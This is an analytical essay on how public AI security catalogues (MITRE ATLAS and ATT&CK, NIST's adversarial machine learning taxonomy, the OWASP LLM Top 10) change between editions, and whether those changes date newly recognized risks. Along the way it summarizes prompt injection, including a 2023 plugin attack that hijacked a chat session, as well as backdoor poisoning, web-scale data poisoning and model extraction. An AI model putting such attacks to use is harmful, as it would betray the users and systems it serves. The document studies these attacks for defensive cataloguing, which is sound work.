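# Revisions of AI failure taxonomies as a record of newly recognized risks

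## What AI failure taxonomies are and who revises them

An AI failure taxonomy is a public catalogue of the ways AI systems go wrong or attackers can make them go wrong. Security teams use these catalogues to plan tests, and standards writers borrow their vocabulary. The publishers revise them as systems change and as people recognize new kinds of failure.

In September 2025 MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, released a new version of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The change notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), list a technique renamed from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Had MITRE recognized a new risk?

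There is a decent case that MITRE's rename did not reflect a newly recognized risk. In 2023, ChatGPT reached websites and other services through add-ons called plugins. MITRE lists a plugin leak from that year among the incidents behind its new techniques. A malicious website, read through a plugin, could take over a chat session and steal the conversation history. So well before the rename, the case material already showed that an outsider could turn a model's connections against its user. By 2025 the industry was talking about agents and tools, and MITRE may simply have updated its terms to match.

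The first argument on the other side is the change in wording. "Compromise" suggests that somebody has broken into a component, while "invocation" suggests that the component works as its maker intended, but for the wrong person. "Tool" also covers much more than most people meant by "plugin", since a tool can be a code interpreter or an email account. The release that included the rename also added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity.

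The change is also hard to count. A rename does not alter the number of techniques, so a graph of the size of ATLAS would not show it, while a comparison of the two lists of names would show one technique removed and another added. Many revisions are ambiguous in this way. The ambiguity matters because revisions are dated, and it is tempting to treat the dates as a record of when people recognized each new failure class. A failure class is a kind of failure or attack, defined by its mechanism, that covers many individual incidents.

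### The basic attacks

Most of the vocabulary comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn statistical patterns from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the main terms.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model produces a wrong output. Altered images have led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the examples used to train the model. Some poisoning leaves a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, such as a square of white pixels, and then does what the attacker wants. Other attacks reveal information about the model or its training data. Model extraction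 recovers details of a model's architecture or of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Membership inference establishes whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data.

Prompt injection, a problem specific to language models, is text that a model treats as instructions, contrary to the intent of its developer or user. It can work because an application typically combines its developer's instructions and other people's text into a single prompt, and the model cannot reliably distinguish them. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in content that the model retrieves.

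Two kinds of system are open to indirect injection, retrieval-augmented generation and agents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents relevant to the user's question, and the model uses them to write its answer. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a browser, a code interpreter or an email account. A hidden instruction in a retrieved document may cause a chatbot to give a false answer, or an agent with access to email to send an email.

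### Who publishes the catalogues, and how a change gets in

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, addresses its taxonomy to the people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. Six people from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security wrote the 2025 edition. Each entry is a class of attack, classified by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. An entry can appear in several places, so counting lines in the index overstates the number of attacks. Prompt injection, for example, has a single identifier but appears four times in the 2025 index, because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private information or get round restrictions on use.

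Changes reach NIST's text mainly through the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and they took comments on a draft. They set out to cover the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks". They needed some filter of this kind because they counted more than 11,354 papers in the field on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. But requiring attacks to be widely studied means that new classes of attack are added late.

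According to the lead author's slides for a 2025 forum, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), NIST asks the public to send in the latest attacks and, in the same list, asks whether any new terminology needs standardizing. Discoveries and changes of wording therefore reach NIST through the same process. The slides describe the taxonomy as "maintained annually", although the editions they name are those of 2023 and 2025, plus a placeholder for the next.

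ATLAS is closer to a database. MITRE (2023) offers it to security analysts and AI developers for threat assessments and for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. As in ATT&CK, each entry is a technique, something an attacker does. Techniques serve tactics, which are aims such as getting into a system or getting data out of it.

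A technique need not be a failure of an AI system. The first one in the data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is "Search Open Technical Databases", which covers reading a company's papers and blog posts to learn what models it runs. This is useful for defenders to know about, but it doesn't involve an AI failure. The file also gives a creation date for every technique, which is useful to a historian. It is the nearest thing in any of the catalogues to a printed listing date, the date on which a catalogue first published an entry for a failure class. The modification dates are less informative. The first seven techniques and sub-techniques in the file all have the same one, 27 May 2026, which looks like the result of a batch edit.

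New techniques come into ATLAS from case studies and from contributors. Each case study reconstructs a single attack. One submission covers an attack on a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority, which led to losses of more than $77 million. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project supported by sixteen companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. The project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, created new ways for outsiders to propose changes, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. These changes probably improve the catalogue, but they also mean that the number of additions in a given year depends partly on how many people MITRE had working on them.

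ATLAS has a looser standard of evidence than its parent catalogue, ATT&CK. MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only when real attackers have used it, but for ATLAS it also accepts laboratory results. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded ATLAS techniques by the evidence for them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A creation date in ATLAS may therefore mark either a published experiment or a real attack, such as a theft.

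The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks broad categories of risk. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for similar lists about ordinary software, first published it in 2023. The current edition, of August 2026, is for developers, architects, and security teams and their chiefs (OWASP, 2026). According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, each entry has a description, examples of attack scenarios and advice on prevention, and none of it is binding.

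Votes have largely decided which ten entries make the OWASP Top 10. For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) planned a vote on the existing entries, a call for new ones, a vote on those, a round of "Merging & Down selection" and a final vote on the ranking. In June 2024 the OWASP newsletter presented 34 candidates. Its editor asked, half-jokingly, whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or Top 40, but it stayed at ten. By October OWASP had 12 candidates left and invited members to pick their ten favourites. An entry can lose a vote, or an editor can merge it into a related one, so its disappearance from such a list does not mean the failure has gone away.

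For 2026, OWASP changed how it ranks the entries in its LLM Top 10. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, the vote now carries three-quarters of the weight, and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, carries the rest. ReversingLabs quotes Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, as saying that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the decision. The change seems an improvement, but it makes the 2026 list harder to compare with earlier ones, since an entry may have moved only because the method changed.

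Academic catalogues have no standing publisher and usually no procedure for revision. Researchers read existing work, sort it and publish the result, and a revision generally means another paper. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) is a typical example. Huwyler collected 47 sources from 2018 to 2025 and arranged their contents in nine domains for readers such as auditors and compliance officers, who have to put a price on AI risk. Each entry is a "sub-threat", which he included if it occurred in a distinct way in operation and had documented evidence.

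Even the size of such a catalogue can be uncertain. Huwyler gives 53 sub-threats in his abstract and 52 in his account of the method, and his lists add up to 53. Extraction attacks appear twice, among the adversarial threats and, as model theft, among the threats to intellectual property. More fundamentally, an author who compiles from earlier publications will mostly list failures that somebody else has already described, so the date of a synthesis shows when the compiler read those publications rather than when the failures were first recognized.

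### Failures without an attacker

Many AI failures involve no adversary. A model may confidently state a falsehood (hallucination), treat one group of people worse than another because of skewed training data, or lose accuracy as the world grows less like the data it learned from (drift). Vassilev calls errors and hallucinations "inherent" risks and distinguishes them from "adversarial" ones, which come from someone deliberately trying to disrupt, evade, compromise or misuse a system. The same wrong answer is an inherent risk if the model made it up and an adversarial one if an attacker instructed the model to give it.

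NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude flaws such as inaccuracy, and they also leave conventional attacks on the computers that run a model to other taxonomies. ATLAS is written entirely from the attacker's point of view, and Huwyler complains with some justification that it largely omits drift, unfairness and unintended behaviour. His own catalogue has domains for biases, unreliable outputs and drift as well as for attacks.

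Most entries in OWASP's list involve an attacker, but Misinformation, seventh in the 2026 edition, can occur without one. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files a critical ticket about a vulnerability that does not exist. An engineer may then spend three hours looking for it.

Because of these boundaries, a failure's absence from a catalogue doesn't necessarily mean that the field hasn't recognized it. If agents began to fail in an entirely new way with no attacker involved, that failure would have no place in NIST's taxonomy, and very probably none in ATLAS, even if everyone in the field knew about it.

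### What the dates would have to mean

A taxonomy's revisions can show when people recognized new failure classes only if its entries change because the failures they cover have changed, not because product names have gone in or out of fashion. The publisher must also keep the same scope and standard of evidence, or change them openly enough for readers to correct for the difference. A year of monthly releases is hard to compare with a year of two or three, and a list that takes incidents into account is hard to compare with one based only on votes.

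Catalogues always list a failure class some time after somebody first describes it. A constant delay would do little harm, because it would shift every date equally and preserve the intervals between discoveries. Uneven delays distort those intervals and can reverse the order of the discoveries. For example, if researchers described one class in January 2023 and another in July 2023, but a catalogue listed the first after 18 months and the second after two, the second would appear in the catalogue ten months before the first.

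Agreement between catalogues would help only if their publishers worked independently, and they do not entirely. Vassilev reports that NIST collaborates with OWASP on the security of agents, and OWASP (2026) maps its risks to NIST's documents and to ATLAS. Zenity, which helped MITRE write the agent techniques, also backs the OWASP list. If all three publishers add a failure in the same year, the three entries could reflect a single act of recognition.

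The new name of the renamed technique doesn't show whether the technique now covers more attacks, but its text might. One test is whether the old wording covered an attack that turns an agent's built-in browser or code interpreter against its user in a system with no plugins. If it did, MITRE changed only a word; otherwise, the revision added a new failure class to ATLAS without adding an entry.

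## What counts as a newly recognized failure class

If the old wording did not cover the attack, the revision added something new to the catalogue. The revision's date could still mean several things, because the listing is the last of four events. The failure becomes technically possible, somebody first describes it, specialists accept it as a separate class, and a catalogue lists it.

These events can be far apart. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning about possibilities one has not thought of, Steele and Stefánsson give the example of the greenhouse effect. Early industrialists burned coal without knowing about it. Scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could change the climate this way, but the harm became fairly widely known only in the 1970s. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers were unaware of one of the best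 reasons for preferring it to imported coal. The date when humanity recognized the danger depends on which of these events counts as recognition.

With AI failures, some of the four events are also much easier to date than others. A failure becomes possible when somebody builds the first system vulnerable to it, and usually nobody records the date. A first description has the date of a paper or blog post, although an earlier one may turn up. A listing has an exact date. Acceptance has no exact date, because specialists adopt a common name gradually and stop arguing at different times about whether the failure is distinct. But acceptance is probably the closest of the four to what people mean by recognition, so anyone who reads the catalogues as a record of recognition is using the listing date as a stand-in.

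The quality of the stand-in varies by publisher. NIST prefers widely studied attacks, so it probably lists them after they have been accepted, but MITRE admits laboratory results to ATLAS and may list a technique before most specialists have heard of it.

Listing dates can show when a catalogue's users became aware of a failure class. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that standard, a security team that plans its tests from a catalogue becomes aware of many failure classes when the catalogue lists them, however long ago papers first described them.

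### Failures that technology created and failures nobody had noticed

The gap between the first two events depends on where the failure came from. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), an economic model of how beliefs change as people become aware of more, distinguishes several sources of new possibilities. One is a new kind of act. In 1942 Enrico Fermi created the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which gave people a new way to produce two familiar things, electricity and explosions. Another is a link between familiar things that nobody had noticed. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The water bred mosquitoes, which the doctors did not know carried yellow fever.

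The plugin attack on ChatGPT resembles the chain reaction. Nobody could have hijacked a chat session through a plugin before plugins existed, so the risk was new rather than overlooked. Membership inference looks more like the yellow fever case, because a hospital that trained a model on patients' files may have been exposing those patients before anyone thought to test for it.

A revision that adds many entries for failures created by new technology is mostly evidence that companies released new products. Many entries for old, unnoticed failures instead show that earlier editions had a gap somebody could have filled, and perhaps that more such gaps remain. Defenders should also respond differently to old failures, because these may already have caused incidents that investigators attributed to something else.

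There is no sharp line between failures that come with a new technology and older ones that people overlooked. The plugin attack needed plugins, but it also exploited the weakness behind all prompt injection, which language models already had. Catalogues rarely help, because an entry normally describes how an attack works but not how long it has been possible. The best available check is to compare the technology's release date with the date the failure was first publicly described. A gap of a few weeks suggests the failure came with the technology, while a gap of several years suggests people overlooked it.

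### Expansion and refinement

Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before, and they usually divide it into expansion and refinement. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, explains the two with an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone thinks tomorrow may be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either cold or hot, which makes eight possibilities. Her awareness grows by refinement if she then realizes that the air may be humid or not, which splits each possibility in two and makes sixteen. It grows by expansion if she instead realizes that the day may be misty, a fifth kind of weather that excludes the other four. This adds two possibilities, cold mist and hot mist, for a total of ten.

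Bradley thinks refinement and expansion should affect her beliefs differently. If she gave cold and cloudy weather a probability of 0.2, refinement keeps that total and divides it between humid and dry versions. Expansion takes probability from everything she had considered before. Suppose she gave cold rain 0.4 and cold snow 0.1, and then adds mist at 0.1. Her other probabilities shrink by a tenth, so cold rain falls to 0.36 and cold snow to 0.09, and cold rain remains four times as likely as cold snow.

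This rule of constant proportions is reverse Bayesianism. For any two possibilities A and B that the person already had in mind, with P for her old probabilities and P⁺ for her new ones,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Karni and Vierø derive reverse Bayesianism from assumptions about how people choose. The name contrasts it with ordinary Bayesian learning, in which new information rules out some possibilities and their probability is redistributed among the rest. Here, some probability moves from the old possibilities to the new ones.

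A security team faces a similar problem when it allocates testing time. If a publisher splits an entry that takes up a fifth of that time, the team can divide the fifth among the parts and leave the rest of its plan unchanged. If the publisher adds a class that no entry covered, the team has to take time from everything else. The difference between these two kinds of change therefore matters to a catalogue's users as well as its historians.

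However, "refinement" and "expansion" can apply differently to Karni and Vierø's model and to a catalogue of failures. Karni and Vierø work with complete states of the world, each of which assigns one consequence to every available act. Two acts and two consequences give 2², or four, such states. Adding a third consequence gives nine, the old four and five new ones. Adding a third act instead gives eight, because each old state splits according to what the new act would lead to. A new technology, treated as a new act, therefore refines the old states in their model, but adding a failure peculiar to that technology may well expand a catalogue. The entries of a catalogue are kinds of failure, so whether a revision is an expansion depends on what the earlier entries covered.

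That question can have two answers. Mahtani imagines a guest in a flat where someone is singing in the shower. As far as the guest knows, only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there. The guest gives each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer, and so also gives 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. This is a refinement of "the landlord or a tenant", because the new person is a tenant, but an expansion of "the landlord or Bob". Steele and Stefánsson propose treating a mixed case as two steps, one of each kind, but Mahtani replies that this case has only one step. I think she is right about this example. Reverse Bayesianism also gives an absurd result here. It requires the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay equal because they began equal, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero.

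Steele and Stefánsson have a restricted version of the rule, which in effect keeps only the probabilities of the landlord and Bob in proportion. The guest can then give them 0.4 each and the other tenant 0.2. But Mahtani constructs a second case with the same form. Someone expects a fair coin to show either heads or the lion on its tails side, then learns that some coins of this kind have Stonehenge there instead. The restricted rule again keeps the first two probabilities in proportion, so if Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion get 0.4 each. Tails then has a total probability of 0.6, which is wrong for a fair coin. Since the two cases have the same form but need different answers, something outside the formal description has to decide between them. Mahtani suggests the attitude a person already had towards the possibility before it came to mind. A guest on a first visit to a large shared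 house would hardly be surprised by another tenant, whereas an old friend of the household would be astonished.

Entries in a failure taxonomy often have a broad title and a narrow set of examples, so a new attack may fit the title but none of the examples. Whether the attack counts as a newly recognized class then depends on how the editors would have filed it if somebody had reported it the day before the revision. Nobody can test this now, but the old definition, its examples and its case studies are reasonable evidence of what the editors would have done.

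One could avoid the difficulty by supposing that people always have a catch-all possibility in mind, "something else", which every discovery refines. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues for the "refinement view" and defends orthodox Bayesianism against critics who think that it would need catch-alls and that catch-alls are defective. Whatever its merits as an account of belief, a catch-all would be useless for dating when a failure class was first recognized. If an entry called "other attacks" covered every later discovery, no revision could ever be an expansion. An entry should therefore count as covering a failure class only if it describes the mechanism.

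### Seven editorial changes

Besides expanding and refining a taxonomy, editors combine, rename and drop entries, take entries from other sources, and change what the whole catalogue covers. Each kind of change needs a test that two people could apply to the same pair of editions and get the same answer.

| Change | What the publisher does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Adds an entry for a failure class that no earlier entry covered | A typical case of the new entry fits nowhere in the old edition |
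| Refinement | Divides an entry into finer ones | Typical cases of all the new entries fit the same old entry |
| Merger | Combines several entries under one | Cases of the new entry fit two or more old entries |
| Renaming | Changes the name only | The same cases fit before and after |
| Change of scope | Admits or excludes a whole kind of system, attacker or evidence | The old boundaries ruled the case out, or the new ones do |
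| Removal | Drops an entry | Cases of the old entry fit nowhere in the new edition |
| Import | Takes over an entry from another catalogue | The other catalogue listed the class first, and a note, a cross-reference or shared text shows the borrowing |

Change of scope and import differ from the rest because they explain why coverage changed and can accompany any addition. For example, when a publisher decides to cover agents and adds an entry for an attack on them, the entry is an expansion caused by a change of scope. The revision alone does not show whether people had only just recognized the failure or had known about it for two years while the catalogue covered something else.

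Publishers should record why they remove entries. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later revised the model so that a discovery could rule out states the person had previously thought possible. Similarly, if a publisher dropped an attack because somebody had shown it could not work, the removal would record a gain in knowledge. But publishers usually drop entries for more mundane reasons.

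### What the tests find in ATT&CK

ATT&CK, the parent catalogue of ATLAS, is a good test case because MITRE has reorganized it more than once and published a reason for nearly every change in the largest reorganization.

The change in a taxonomy's number of entries can be a poor measure of how many risks were newly recognized. In 2020 MITRE added sub-techniques, which are more specific entries under a technique, to the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks. The number of techniques fell from 266 to 156. There were 260 sub-techniques in the March trial version, by MITRE's count, and 272 in the final July version. Counting only techniques would suggest that 110 ways of attacking a computer had disappeared. Including sub-techniques brings the total to 428, which would suggest 162 discoveries in a single release. The July release notes list 201 items under "New Techniques", which would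 suggest even more.

According to the reasons MITRE gives, most of those 201 items came from existing techniques. For 113 of them, MITRE broke the behaviour out of an existing technique. For example, it divided "OS Credential Dumping", the theft of passwords from an operating system, into eight sub-techniques according to where the system keeps the passwords or how the thief gets them. Another 46 were existing techniques that became sub-techniques, and 25 were new headings that grouped similar behaviour, such as "Phishing". Only one, "Compromise Client Software Binary", has the reason "New technique based on contribution".

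Most of the remaining sixteen look like refinements. MITRE describes credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on other sites, as a variation of "Brute Force", and it added three kinds of account discovery only to match the divisions of another technique. A few are harder to classify. MITRE's reason for "Parent PID Spoofing" is that it involves manipulating tokens, but that doesn't show whether the old text on tokens already covered it. The 2020 release therefore contains between one and seventeen candidates for an expansion, and I expect a careful reading of the old text would bring the number close to one. Even the one clear candidate was probably not new to attackers, because MITRE only includes techniques in ATT&CK that have been used in real attacks.

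The same list shows that renaming an entry can change what it covers. MITRE renamed "API Hooking" to "Credential API Hooking" and notes that it narrowed the technique to credential theft because those were the examples it had. Someone comparing only the names would record this as a change of wording, but some cases that fitted the old entry no longer fit the new one.

MITRE deprecated eleven techniques in that release, but none because the attack had stopped working, so the labels are misleading here too. MITRE had split three of the eleven, including "Scripting", into sub-techniques, so their content was still there. It considered another three redundant or too general, and it dropped the remaining five, such as "Hypervisor", for lack of use by real attackers. In the March trial version, MITRE treated "Commonly Used Port" as replaced by another technique, but in the final July version it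 treated it as withdrawn.

In its recent notes, MITRE says that a revoked object has a replacement, while a deprecated one has none and is no longer in use. This distinction could help identify removals, since only deprecations should count as removals, but "Scripting" shows that the labels need to be checked, at least for older releases.

Version 19 (April 2026) split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", which covers hiding from security tools, and "Defense Impairment", which covers disabling them. This change should be coded as a refinement, because attackers had long done both and the old tactic covered both. Counting tactics alone would wrongly suggest a newly discovered aim of attackers, since the number of tactics for company networks rose from 14 to 15.

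Techniques for company networks also rose in version 19, from 216 to 222. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, mentions "a handful of new techniques", so some of the increase may be genuine. But some apparent additions are old material under new identifiers. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, MITRE revoked "Impair Defenses", merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique called "Disable or Modify Tools", and gave the other sub-techniques new identifiers. A program that compared identifiers would report one group of attacks as removed and another as added.

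In the part of ATT&CK for industrial control systems, the number of techniques fell from 83 to 79, and 18 sub-techniques appeared for the first time. MITRE had turned nine old techniques into sub-techniques of five new, broader techniques, which accounts for the whole fall of four. For instance, "Default Credentials" and "Hardcoded Credentials" both went under "Insecure Credentials". The other nine sub-techniques may cover something new, but we would have to compare them with the old text to find out.

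In version 20, of October 2026, MITRE restored "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", a technique for attacking phones that it had last included in version 11. The technique covers tricking people into installing malicious apps from outside the official stores. MITRE's *Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means* (2018), the page for the technique, retains a creation date of 17 October 2018, and its examples include malware that security researchers described in 2013. But restoring it raised the number of mobile techniques from 77 to 78, so a graph of totals would show one newly recognized attack in 2026, eight years after MITRE first listed it and at least thirteen years after researchers first described it. The page also cites reports from 2025 and 2026 on newer malware, which may be why MITRE brought the technique back. A year earlier, MITRE had also restored "Abuse Accessibility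 Features", last included in version 6.

Creation dates handle restored techniques better than totals do, but they don't show that the technique was missing for several versions. A team using the current catalogue during that time would not have found it.

ATT&CK also has examples of changed scope and of import. In October 2019 MITRE added or updated 36 techniques to cover cloud platforms. In October 2020 it retired PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of what attackers do before they break in, and added two tactics to the main catalogue to cover the same activity. The same release extended coverage to network equipment. Techniques rose from 156 to 177 and sub-techniques from 272 to 348 in about three months, but MITRE had already catalogued the preparatory attacks, so the increase is not evidence of unusually fast discovery.

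### The coding rule

ATT&CK suggests a procedure for the catalogues of AI failure, with the seven tests as its core.

1. Compare each edition with the one immediately before it. Match entries by their text, and treat names and identifiers as hints.
2. Take typical cases of each new or altered entry and file them in the old edition. If they fit one old entry, code a renaming when it has a single successor with the same coverage and a refinement when it has several. If they fit several old entries, code a merger. If they fit none, code an expansion. Ignore catch-all entries.
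3. For every expansion, check whether the publisher had changed the scope or its standard of evidence, and whether another catalogue already listed the class. Add "change of scope" or "import" where the evidence supports it.
4. For every entry that has gone, look for a successor. Code a removal only if some of its cases no longer fit anywhere, and note the publisher's reason. A restored entry keeps its first listing date.
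5. Where the old text supports two readings, record both and give two counts. The low count includes only clear expansions with no change of scope or import behind them. The high count includes every expansion and every doubtful case.
6. Count failure classes rather than entries, and give each its listing date. Record the first public description separately, along with the release of the technology if the failure depends on one.

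## The NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy: changes between editions

The coding rule requires consecutive versions of the same catalogue. NIST has published four versions of its taxonomy since 2019. Two are final editions and two are drafts, one of which NIST never finished.

### Four documents and their dates

NIST released the first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), as a draft on 30 October 2019. Four of its five authors worked for MITRE, so NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's ATLAS have partly shared origins. The draft set a comment deadline of 16 December, which NIST (2019) later gave as 30 January 2020. NIST published no further version until 8 March 2023, when it withdrew the draft and released a replacement by Alina Oprea and Apostol Vassilev with a new structure. Vassilev and colleagues took comments on the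 replacement until 30 September.

NIST labels the final version of that second draft "E2023", for the 2023 edition, but its review board approved the text on 2 January 2024 and NIST published it two days later. Using the label to date its new entries can therefore place them up to a year too early. The March 2023 draft has the same label with "ipd" (initial public draft) on the end, so "NIST's 2023 taxonomy" may mean either document, though they differ greatly on language models. The March draft has two sentences and a glossary entry on prompt injection, while the final version has about ten pages on it.

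The labels also make the interval before the next edition, E2025, look like two years. The review board approved E2025 on 20 March 2025, and NIST published Vassilev and colleagues' text on 24 March, less than fifteen months after the previous edition.

There is no sign of a later edition. NIST marked the 2019 draft obsolete on the day it published the replacement, and its page for the 2025 edition has no such notice, which is decent evidence that this edition is still current. It is weaker evidence that no new draft exists, since a final edition can stay in force while people comment on its successor.

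### From the 2019 draft to the 2023 draft

Tabassi and colleagues divided adversarial machine learning into attacks, defences and consequences, and grouped attack techniques by when they happen. During training, an attacker could get access to the data or poison it. After training, an attacker could evade the model or use it as an "oracle", sending it inputs and studying the outputs to learn about the model or its data.

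In the March 2023 draft, Vassilev and colleagues instead sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability stops the system from working properly, an attack on integrity makes its outputs wrong, and an attack on privacy reveals something about the model or its training data. Their figure lists fourteen named attacks. Most of these attacks are also in the 2019 draft, although most of the names are not used there.

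The new draft changed several terms from the 2019 draft. Most of "logic corruption", which meant tampering with the learning algorithm or the model itself, became "model poisoning". "Inversion", which recovers training data from a model, became "reconstruction". A glossary entry for "training data extraction attack" became "memorization", and "error-specific poisoning attack" became "targeted poisoning". The new draft also had "clean-label poisoning", in which the attacker can change training examples but not their labels. This is a special case of what the 2019 draft called "input manipulation".

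Three attacks have no obvious predecessor. The clearest case is the energy-latency attack, which makes a model use more time and energy than it should. Tabassi and colleagues mentioned loss of speed among the consequences of attacks, but they had only two categories of attack on a finished model, evasion and oracle attacks, and slowing a model down fits neither. Adding the energy-latency attack therefore expanded the taxonomy. The addition also seems to reflect a fairly new discovery, since the 2023 draft cites only one paper for the attack and describes it as recent.

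Backdoor poisoning is harder to code. The draft traces it to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The 2019 draft covered that part of the attack, but its text on poisoning didn't cover adding the patch to an image after training. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. This favours coding an expansion, but the old text supports either reading.

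Property inference, the third, reveals a general fact about the training data, such as the share of people in it with some sensitive attribute. The 2019 draft described oracle attacks broadly enough to include it, as inferring "characteristics of the model or data", but property inference is not one of the draft's three kinds of oracle attack. The oldest dated paper NIST cites for property inference is from 2015.

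The March 2023 revision contains between one and three expansions. Two of the three candidates were already in print when NIST published its 2019 draft, so the revision was at least partly a correction. The 2019 draft omitted them because Tabassi and colleagues took the themes that seemed most prevalent in more than a dozen survey articles. Their five main surveys were all from 2018, so an attack first described in 2017 had little time to become a common theme in them.

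The glossary shrank from 104 entries in Tabassi and colleagues' edition to 53 in the 2023 draft, mostly because the new team had a different view of a glossary's purpose. Tabassi and colleagues left out general machine learning terms, while the 2023 draft defines "classification" and "supervised learning". Eight of the 104 earlier entries were only cross-references to synonyms.

NIST dropped some named attacks from the glossary, including the "enchanting attack", in which an adversary predicts the future states of a system that learns by trial and error and lures it into a chosen one. NIST gives no reason for dropping the term. Such an attack may still fit under evasion if it works by altering the system's inputs, so the missing term does not show that NIST removed the attack from the taxonomy.

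A term can also keep its name while its meaning narrows. In the 2019 glossary, a membership attack could reveal either that a record was in the training set or only that it came from the same distribution as the training data. The later definition includes only the first case.

### The split between predictive and generative AI

The largest reorganization came between the March 2023 draft and the January 2024 edition. Vassilev and colleagues made the type of AI system a new dimension of the taxonomy and wrote separate chapters and figures for predictive and generative AI. Predictive systems mostly sort inputs into classes or estimate numbers, and generative systems produce text, images and other content. The March draft had a single figure, and it discussed language models in its introduction and chatbots in a short passage near the end.

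The new edition's chapter on predictive AI largely repeats the old taxonomy, keeping thirteen of the fourteen names from the March figure. The fourteenth, memorization, moved to the chapter on generative AI as "data extraction". This was only a renaming, because NIST gives both terms the same short definition, "ability to extract training data from generative models". The draft credits Carlini and colleagues with the first practical demonstration, in a 2019 paper.

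The generative chapter repeats several old attacks, including data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and membership inference. NIST covers them again because companies build generative systems differently. One company typically trains a large model on text and images collected from the web, and others adapt it. According to the January 2024 edition, researchers have caused targeted failures by poisoning only 0.001% of such a collection. An attacker might only need to buy some expired web domains that the collection draws from. This matters to defenders, but it isn't an expansion under the coding rule, because a known attack became easier to carry out against a new kind of target.

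The split makes counting harder too. The 2025 edition's index of attacks, probably the easiest place to count them, has 36 lines but only 23 different identifiers and 21 different names, because entries recur. Model poisoning has three identifiers, each for a different goal or setting. Five names appear in both the predictive and generative halves. Someone who compared the 36 lines with the fourteen names of March 2023 would conclude that the number of known attacks had more than doubled in two years.

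The predictive half of the index, by contrast, has the same thirteen names as the January 2024 figure, so NIST has listed no new class of attack on predictive AI since March 2023. Research continued during that time. For the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues found more than 5,000 papers from 2021 and 2022 on one preprint server. The later count, which runs to July 2024, was over 11,354, implying roughly 6,000 more papers in nineteen months if the searches were comparable.

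Perhaps those papers contained no new kind of attack on predictive systems, or NIST's classes may be so broad that a new kind would not need its own entry. "Evasion" covers almost any alteration of an input that makes a trained model give a wrong answer, so even a very original attack could fit. Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell them apart from the index.

NIST revised what it wrote about attacks already in the taxonomy. The 2025 edition has new sections on real-world evasion and poisoning. In March 2023, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that membership inference generally exposes less private information than reconstruction does, but the January 2024 edition dropped that comparison. Such revisions can record new knowledge without changing the list of attacks.

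### Prompt injection

The 2019 draft does not mention prompt injection. In March 2023, Vassilev and colleagues described it in their discussion of chatbots as a recently emerged kind of attack. Their glossary defined it as malicious plain-text instructions that cause a generative system to write about a topic its designers had prohibited. They left it out of the figure, and they thought their taxonomy did not cover some of the harms from attacks on chatbots.

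By January 2024, prompt injection was central to the generative AI chapter, which has one section on direct and one on indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare attacks that exploit the mixing of instructions and data to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an ordinary web form. NIST was therefore reporting a recent discovery about language models that belonged to a decades-old family of software flaws.

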